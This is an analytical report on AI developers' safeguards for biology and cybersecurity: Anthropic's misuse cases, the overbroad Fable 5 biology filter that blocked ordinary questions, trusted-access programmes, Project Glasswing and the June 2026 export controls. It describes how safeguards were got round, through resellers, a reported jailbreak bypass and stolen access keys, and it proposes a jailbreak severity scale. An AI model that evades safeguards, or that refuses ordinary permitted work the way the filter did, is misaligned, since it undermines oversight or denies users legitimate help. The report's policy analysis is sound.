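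The scientists' efforts to get around Anthropic's restrictions look more suspicious, but they too have an ordinary explanation. Koblentz told Gounder that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists may just want the best tools for their research and careers. Anyone who uses Claude in a country where it is unavailable has to get around the restriction, including a cancer researcher. The evasion is therefore almost no evidence of which users are dangerous, though concealment beyond what a user needs to get access is somewhat stronger evidence.

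Koblentz would judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications and interests, the institution's connections, the funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. This supports half of Anthropic's argument, because nearly all of that evidence is outside the request. But a company would need much more than a name and a university address. An intelligence agency might have such evidence, but a company's customer-verification team usually would not.

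By contrast, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He thinks only trusted researchers should have access to models this capable in biology, and he wants to deny it to scientists in Russia, China and North Korea because, he says, those countries are still developing prohibited weapons. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and also reviewed the report, saw the cases as real-world evidence of bad actors seeking help from AI.

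Weber's description goes further than the published evidence. His policy does not depend on that description, though, because someone who thinks a country has a secret programme may want to exclude all its biologists without knowing which of them take part. Excluding them all would reduce the help available to the programme, but also to scientists who have nothing to do with it. Some of these scientists study diseases that are common where they live and rare in the countries where Claude is available.

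Vetting could also approve people who should be refused. Several of the scientists in these cases might have passed an institutional check if they had worked in a supported country, and so might the US Army biodefence scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. The person using an account may also not be the account holder who was checked, as Anthropic found with the intermediaries. In the chikungunya case, the unauthorised service turned to a competitor's model when Claude refused. Gounder notes that Anthropic does not say which model this was or whether it answered.

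Accidents would remain a risk even if everyone's intentions were fully known. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may lead more people with benign or ambiguous intentions to work with dangerous materials, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories without proper safety arrangements. A trusted-access programme could reduce this risk by checking whether a laboratory is equipped for the work as well as verifying its staff's identities.

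The cases give more support to Anthropic's claim that a classifier is not enough than to its claim that trusted access is "the only safe way" to offer advanced biological capabilities. None of them tested vetting, and other protections exist. GovAI's paper on coding agents also recommends mandatory screening of DNA orders, which applies whatever model the customer has used. Restrictions on specialised biology software may become less effective too. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, introduces a test of whether agents can recreate such software from limited public information. If they can, keeping a tool private may not stop other people from gaining its capabilities.

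Vetting is useful even when a company cannot determine its users' intentions. If the company knows who they are, it can ask them questions, hold their institutions responsible and prevent a banned user from returning under another name.

### The 30-day review

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Some had notable dual-use potential, and most were ordinary civilian science, which fits Koblentz's warning about affiliations.

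The company does not say how many efforts count as "some". If "most" means more than half, "some" could be anything from two to 17 of the 35 (about 6% to 49%). The company also does not describe the projects, so outside biologists cannot say whether they would have divided them the same way. McPhillips's CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all of the roughly 35 efforts as involving potentially concerning activity, which reverses the main finding.

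The number is also a poor guide to how common such research is among Claude's users as a whole, because Anthropic looked only at selected institutions and could count only activity it connected with them. If a similar search of American and European universities found the same share of dual-use work, the 35 efforts would mainly be evidence of how much modern biology is dual use.

### What Anthropic can see and what outsiders can check

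An AI company can see early drafts, abandoned ideas and scientists' questions about experiments they have not yet run, all of which a government inspector would struggle to obtain. Anthropic writes that researchers sometimes disclose secrets by accident and that these can help governments prepare for biological threats. This also gives honest scientists a reason for caution, because an unpublished idea may be a laboratory's most valuable asset, and some will not want a foreign company to study it or pass it to the authorities.

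Anthropic sees much less of what users do offline than of what they do with Claude. It inferred from the data files that the bird flu group probably had physical access to virus samples, but it could not visit the laboratory. It does not know what the scientists did with Claude's answers, and its report of how much Claude helped them is its own estimate.

Outsiders can see even less. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, because identifying people who may have done nothing wrong could expose them to harm. But without the names, nobody outside the company can look up the scientists' publications, ask for their side of the story or apply Koblentz's tests. Anthropic published technical traces from its cybercrime cases that other companies can look for in their own systems, but the biology cases have no equivalent. Press accounts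 such as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) rely on the company's report. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, which is different from reviewing the conversations behind it.

Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the cases. It published them while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it already offers the kind of trusted access it recommends. But it admitted that banned users came back and that its classifier let through work that worried its own investigators, which a company concerned only with its image would probably have left out.

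Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. "The bad news is that those efforts were voluntary," he added, in a comment that Gounder quotes. No US policy requires developers to have their models assessed for national security risks in biology. Companies and federal officials instead consult each other voluntarily, according to Bettelheim and Owens. Inglesby thinks the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models. A company that publishes cases voluntarily can stop or choose which ones to release.

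Outside review can change how much confidence a company's conclusion deserves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a different Anthropic report, from February 2026, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Reviewers bound to secrecy could also examine the biology cases without exposing the scientists.

The reviewers could also test Anthropic's inference. They would mix the five projects with similar ones from universities that nobody suspects, remove all names, and ask biologists to rate how concerning each project is. The biologists would then learn the institutions and rate the projects again. If the five stood out only in the second rating, the concern would be based on the institutions rather than the research, and the reviewers could ask whether Anthropic has enough evidence about those institutions to justify it.

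## The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a filter that sent almost every question about biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would redirect questions about biological and chemical research.

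The filter blocked even school-level biology. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, complained on X that it treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a June news report. Another user asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 to be used for laboratory management software that was not for research. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. These complaints show that false positives were easy to find, but they are a poor measure of how common the errors were, because people rarely post about questions that go through.

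Anthropic began to replace the filter on 6 August, starting with its own apps and developer platform. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Fable 5 itself answered many more requests to explain symptoms, interpret laboratory results and teach biology, and doctors could use it for more of their clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model. The public had used Fable 5 with the original filter for less than six weeks, because a US export-control order had taken the model offline from 12 June to 1 July.

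### From written rules to a blocked question

The filter is a safety classifier. Anthropic's staff first write rules, which the company calls the classifier's constitution, describing what to block and what to allow. They then prepare training examples that follow the rules. They might mark a question about how vaccines work as allowed and a request to redesign a toxin as blocked. After training on many examples, the classifier can sort requests that nobody anticipated. For the August version, Anthropic rewrote the rules to include more detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier.

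The classifier checks each request before Fable 5 answers, and it can also interrupt an answer in progress. It examines everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Anthropic describes this in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2. After a biology block, Claude's apps rerun the request on Opus 5, tell the user about the switch, and stay with Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back.

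Programmers who connect their own software to Claude have to set up this switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request ends without an answer, so an agent that has worked for hours could stop because of one web page it opened. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests from various users set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

When the filter flags a harmless question, falling back to Opus 5 inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. A student who asks how cells divide still gets an answer, probably one just as good as Fable 5's. But fallback protects the public only if the second model cannot give an attacker much help, or has effective filters of its own. Opus 5 has its own safety systems, and Anthropic judges it less capable in biology than Fable 5.

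That judgement needs frequent review because the weaker class of models is also improving. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, on a test of designing new proteins that attach to a target, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, above Mythos 5.1 at 79.1% but below Mythos 5.2 at 85.1%. Anthropic still sends Fable's blocked biology questions to the older Opus 5, so those users don't get the newest Opus model's abilities.

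Anthropic also charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An attacker who sends thousands of requests to see what gets through has to pay for each one, but so does a biologist whose harmless question the classifier blocks by mistake. The company does not charge for the same kind of block in cybersecurity. It explains the difference by saying that biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026. This suggests that the August revision worked, although Anthropic does not publish the rates.

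A classifier also works only where the company has switched it on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in August, when Fable 5 was only two months old, so most of those months must have come before its release. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, so the gap was probably less dangerous than a similar one in the public product would have been. Even so, a very large number of conversations lacked the company's main automatic protection in biology.

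The other layers of protection matter most when a classifier fails or is missing, because staff can still find misuse afterwards and close the account. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it also planned to reward people who report weaknesses and to fix them quickly.

### What moving the boundary does

A classifier of this kind typically estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones. The developer can avoid this trade-off only if the classifier separates harmful requests from innocent ones perfectly, which it cannot do when malicious and legitimate users send the same question.

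Anthropic sets the boundary so that the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, and it calls this range of requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the idea with the model's cybersecurity filter, which has the same structure. If the classifier slightly underestimates the danger of a harmful request, the request may still fall inside the margin and be blocked. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who finds a small gap in the filter may get help only with the harmless requests in the margin.

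At Fable 5's launch, the biology filter's safety margin was so wide that it covered most of the subject. The August update moved the boundary closer to the dangerous material, which by Anthropic's reasoning left less room for the classifier to be wrong. But the company also retrained the classifier to recognise finer differences between requests. This can reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through, which moving the boundary alone usually cannot do.

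The 85% figure does not show how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold. Suppose that users send 1,000 biology requests, ten of them harmful, and that the old filter blocks all ten along with 600 harmless ones. A better classifier might block the same ten and only 80 harmless ones. A classifier that was no better, but had a higher threshold, might block nine harmful requests and 80 harmless ones. Total blocks would fall by about 85% in both cases, from 610 to 90 in the first and to 89 in the second, but the second filter would miss a harmful request that the old one blocked.

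To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests each version missed in testing. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no number. Publishing an overall rate would help attackers little, because it wouldn't show them which requests get through. The company could also let independent testers run both versions on the same confidential set of requests and publish only the comparison.

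### Why Anthropic did not wait

Anthropic made the filter broad mainly because it found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", which it explained as capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give practical support with others. Anthropic also cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 annual threat assessment, which judged that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Skilled people in such programmes can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

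Anthropic had three realistic choices in June. It could release the model with a narrower filter and risk missing dangerous requests, block nearly all biology requests, or hold the model back until it had a more precise classifier. It estimated that waiting would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Programmers, lawyers and others with no interest in biology would have had to wait too.

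The broad filter was better than a delay for almost everyone, including most biologists. A virologist whose requests fell back to Opus 4.8 could do the same work as before the launch, and could also use Fable 5 for coding or editing that did not trigger the filter. Anthropic reported in June that in areas where the classifiers did not trigger, Fable 5's test scores were broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Customers who had bought access for drug discovery because of the company's publicity had the most reason to complain, along with people whose unrelated work the filter interrupted.

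Comparing the broad filter with a narrower one is harder. If Fable 5 was as dangerous as Anthropic thought, avoiding even a slight chance of catastrophe justified a few weeks of annoying false positives. If it was not, Anthropic withheld a useful tool from scientists for little benefit. The blogger Cremieux takes the second view in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, which accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology. Cremieux fears that such claims will bring harsh regulation and delay new treatments.

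This criticism is partly fair, because the evidence for "significant uplift" comes from Anthropic's own assessments, and nobody has repeated the Active Site laboratory trial with Fable 5. However, the company had to decide before better evidence existed, and it could loosen a filter later but not take back dangerous help it had already given.

The filter also made the claim harder for outsiders to check. Several independent organisations could not evaluate Fable 5 fully because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because anyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic store prompts and answers for 30 days. Testing the public model can show how well the filter works, but evaluators need access to a version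 with fewer safeguards to measure the model's underlying abilities.

False-positive figures don't measure the regulatory harm Cremieux fears. If a developer repeatedly describes ordinary biology as dangerous, officials and other companies may become too cautious about AI in the whole field. But a serious attack planned with an unfiltered model would probably lead to stricter rules than any company's warnings would. For researchers who want lasting access, it may therefore be safer to start with a broad filter, provided the developer keeps carefully loosening it.

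### What biologists still cannot use

The August update changed fairly little for professional biologists. Anthropic still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifiers block a large share of dual-use questions, including those about drug design. A cancer researcher can ask Fable 5.2 to explain a published result, but may lose access to the model if they ask for help designing a molecule that acts on the tumour.

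The loss barely shows in test results for science as a whole. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research tasks, the company reported scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, so the safeguards lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, about 16 points below Fable. If the same gap applied to biology, a researcher whose questions always went to an Opus model would lose most of the benefit of the newer model. The actual gap depends on the task, and Opus 5.5 came much closer to Mythos 5.2 on protein design.

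Some of the blocked work is also urgent for medicine. Toxicologists test whether a possible drug will poison patients, and virologists need to grow a virus to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. The filter would probably send similar research to the weaker model today.

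### Vetting biologists for access

Life science professionals can apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Anthropic said in *Expanding our support for scientists*, published on 27 August, that it was working with the US government to build an access programme for life sciences research and development, and had enrolled the first participants. Vetted life scientists can now use Mythos 5.2, which has different safeguards from Fable 5.2 but is no more intelligent.

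Laboratories accepted into the programme still work under "a refined set of safeguards", and by default Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. This retention could put off a drug company, whose unpublished molecules may be its most valuable asset. Anthropic is developing a system that would store prompts and answers on the customer's own computers and monitor them there automatically. Until it is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing any of their data can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no similar exception for life scientists.

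Monitoring remains useful after a company has checked someone's identity, because vetting happens once and people and projects change. A laboratory might join to study a vaccine and take on riskier work a year later, or someone might steal a member's password. Thirty days of records would help staff notice a sudden change in an account's requests. They would be less useful for spotting a project that gradually becomes dangerous over several years, unless staff save their findings from earlier reviews.

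OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for biologists. Access is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended use of the models. Approved customers receive more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation and other acute risks, and monitors for abuse.

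OpenAI's check on biosafety controls addresses the risk of accidents, which an identity check would not. The biosafety check would be stronger if someone visited the laboratory, but a software company has little experience of such inspections and would need help from public authorities or specialist organisations.

Both companies still block the most dangerous help even for people they trust. This limits the damage if they approve the wrong person, and it hinders legitimate researchers relatively little, since few of them need help with weaponisation. A defence laboratory that tests protective equipment might be an exception, but it could make a separate arrangement with the developer and the government instead of relying on a general programme for biologists.

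### Researchers without an institution behind them

OpenAI requires applicants to request a form from their account representative, which is easy for a large drug company that speaks to its representative every week. A biotechnology firm with two employees may have no representative, no service agreement, and no biosafety officer to answer questions about its controls. The requirements are reasonable for a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, but they can also exclude a small team that works entirely on computers.

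Anthropic's cheaper plan for scientists only partly fills this gap. The company announced 10,000 places for one year, with free standard subscriptions and premium ones at $15 a month. A verified research leader can add the other researchers in the laboratory. The plan is only for academic and nonprofit institutions, so founders of small companies and independent scientists do not qualify. Any researcher can apply separately for up to $50,000 in usage credits for a project, but the credits do not remove the biology filter. When it announced the plan, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models for now.

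Limiting Mythos to vetted users can widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories. Suppose a vetted drug company and an unvetted university group are looking for a treatment for the same disease. The company can use Mythos to plan its experiments while the university group works with Opus, and the company's results then help it raise more money. A developer could narrow the gap by offering a lighter check for low-risk projects, such as analysing existing data, and keeping the demanding one for work on dangerous pathogens. It would then have to make sure that users stayed within their approved projects.

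Small laboratories could also share access through a university or public research institute that has the staff to complete the checks. The institute would have to give the developer a separate record for each laboratory. Otherwise the developer would face the same difficulty as in the smallpox-family case, where an intermediary's account mixed the work of more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Researchers in countries where a company does not offer its models cannot become customers, so they cannot ask for vetting, however good their laboratories are. Some will do without or use an open-weight model, and others will buy access from an unauthorised reseller, as dozens of life scientists did in the chikungunya case. The developer then knows less about these buyers than about almost any other users, although some would have been willing to give their names and describe their work.

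## Limiting access to a model that finds software flaws

Two months before it launched Fable 5 with its biology filter, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its computer security capabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to selected defenders so that they could repair their programs before others had a similar tool.

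### Why finding flaws is dual use

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, such as read private files or take over the computer. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of one. Finding a vulnerability reveals where and why a program is weak, which helps defenders write a patch (a correction that users install) and helps intruders write an exploit. Defenders often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real.

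Finding one flaw can make millions of people safer, because the patch protects every computer that installs it. Security specialists have therefore long believed that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly does more good than harm, and Anthropic quotes the US government as taking the same view. The finder usually tells the program's maintainers privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. But a patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so people who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

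When Anthropic later wrote the rules for Fable 5's security filter, it sorted requests by how much they favour attackers. Fable 5 should never help write ransomware and should always help fix a known flaw. Breaking into a network is harder to classify, because a professional with the owner's permission takes much the same steps as a criminal. Anthropic decided Fable 5 should refuse such work until the company could limit this help to people it knows.

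### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software access to the model. They were to search their own programs and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, a million output tokens would cost $125, about three times the price of Fable 5.2.

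The flaws that Mythos Preview found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in video software. Automated tests had run the line of code containing the second flaw five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have since fixed both flaws.

On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it looked for organisations whose code many others rely on and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

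### What the defenders found and repaired

According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities after about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

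Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Specialists, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real flaws but only 1,094 (62%) as serious ones. The model was therefore usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable in judging its severity. Anthropic projects that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious, assuming that the unchecked findings turn out to be serious at the same rate as the checked ones.

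Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic may have missed patches released without an announcement. But some maintainers also asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. They were already sorting through many poor AI-written bug reports, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch.

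Businesses that repaired their own code were faster because they did not have to persuade an outside volunteer to act. Customers of Claude Security, a product that then ran on a public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

When repair is the bottleneck, faster searching helps less than the large totals of flaws found suggest. If a program has 300 serious flaws and its maintainers can repair 20 a month, the repairs will take 15 months whether a model finds all the flaws in a week or over half a year. The faster search still lets maintainers start with the worst flaws, if someone has judged their severity correctly.

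### How large the advance was

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits as separate skills.

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at writing exploits. On an index that Epoch built from about 15 tests, most of which measure this skill, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had considered its equal, was about three months ahead. The confusion arose partly because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

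The evidence that the model was better at finding vulnerabilities is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching. If a company spends ten times as much as before and finds twice as many flaws, it cannot tell whether the new model or the extra spending was responsible. Somebody would have to spend the same amount on an older model and compare the results.

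The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that older models were already very good at finding flaws. However, a program checked this heavily may have few flaws left, which makes curl a poor guide to ordinary software.

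Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in searching for flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. If so, withholding it hindered attackers more than defenders, because attackers need working exploits and the model was much better than earlier ones at writing them. Public models could already help defenders find and repair flaws, which is mainly what they need to do.

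### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export.

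On the same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would cut off every customer's access to the model because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon over the next two weeks and trained a new classifier, which stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

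### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the reported bypass had also alarmed the government, which had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the technology locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

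Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official also accused the company of "recklessness" in its response to the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

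The two sides disagree about what the bypass exposed. Anthropic tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Haiku 4.5. But Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model.

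Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic's is easier to check because Anthropic names the models, and anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, and a bypass that people have used to find only minor flaws might let them find serious ones with more effort.

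That possibility is also the best reply to the R Street Institute, a think tank, which objected that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, a model the government had not restricted. Fable 5 had more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards, so a similar gap could matter more. The government would still need evidence that this gap gave access to those abilities. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He added that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

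An order barring foreigners' access is a reasonable response to fear of foreign military intelligence, although a spy could use an American's account. It is less suited to dealing with a bypass, which works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 while Glasswing's foreign partners lost access to Mythos 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

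The legal basis was also in dispute. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department was using this power under a 2018 law for the first time. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use Claude over the internet and the export rules do not cover remote access. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the authority plausible but the facts unclear.

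When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests that something had changed, which could have been the new classifier, the government's own preparations or a better understanding of the original report.

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release through a transparent process set out in law, but it objected to the standard applied here. No developer can yet prevent every bypass, so the company argued that withdrawing models over a single narrow bypass would stop almost every developer from releasing new ones.

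### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The dispute was harder to settle because AI companies and governments had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic therefore began to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
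- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of use, which Anthropic calls ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with AI someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the provisional level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

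A hypothetical jailbreak makes a model point out one type of flaw in any program. It works on the first attempt, and the researcher who discovered it has told only the developer. If several public models find the same flaws without a jailbreak, its capability gain is zero and so is its level, however broad and easy to use it is.

Now suppose that no other tool can find these flaws and that the answers would save an expert weeks of work. Capability gain, breadth and ease of use are now all high, but discoverability stays at zero as long as the researcher keeps the technique secret. If somebody posts it on a public forum, discoverability jumps to the maximum and the level may rise, even though the model has not changed. A new assessment two years later might return to zero because every ordinary scanner detects the flaw by then. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability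 from 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been serious but would score zero today.

The bypass that led to the export controls would probably be rated level 0 if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic published the draft after the dispute, and its own defence relies on the criterion that can end the scoring. The criterion is still reasonable because it applies the idea of marginal risk to a single jailbreak. But its baseline moves, as it does in some companies' risk thresholds, so a jailbreak can drop to level 0 even though an attacker could still do just as much harm with it.

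### Trusted access for security work

In April Anthropic kept a model from the public, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone and varied the safeguards by customer. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (7 May 2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got fewer refusals when they looked for flaws, analysed malicious software or checked that a patch worked. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attempts to break into a system. OpenAI intended that version to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable.

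OpenAI also requires approved users to protect their accounts against phishing, since a thief who took over one would gain its permissions. Even approved users cannot get help with stealing credentials, spreading malicious software or attacking other people's systems.

The two companies' arrangements have since become more alike. Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach in June, when it released one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, each with its own safeguards. In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for more advanced research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three tiers since October. Glasswing partners move into the highest tier, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applicants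 for it.

OpenAI has begun to restrict access to stronger security capabilities, as well as permission to use existing ones. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, Shao (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, outperforms the public GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks. Only a small group of Red customers could use it at first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* emphasises that the company trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set. This training reduces the chance that an agent enters the wrong system, but it doesn't help if an approved customer lies about which systems it may test.

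The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen access keys to run attacks at other people's expense. A criminal who stole a member's key would also face only the weaker safeguards applied to that member. Anthropic has partly addressed such theft by requiring members of its lowest tier to stop using access keys by 15 December. Until then, each key expires after seven days.

A company can also share a model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 now works inside finished security products. The customer receives a list of flaws or suggested patches but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Such a product still reveals weaknesses in any code a customer submits, so the company has to make sure that customers submit only their own code. This is difficult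 with open-source programs, which anyone can copy.

### Organisations left outside

By early June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, about one in a thousand had access.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access. A security company with access can build products that its competitors cannot match. The AI companies benefit too, because keeping a dangerous tool from criminals also makes it a more exclusive product. Outsiders therefore have a reason to want clear rules on who gets access, even if the companies' safety concerns are sincere.

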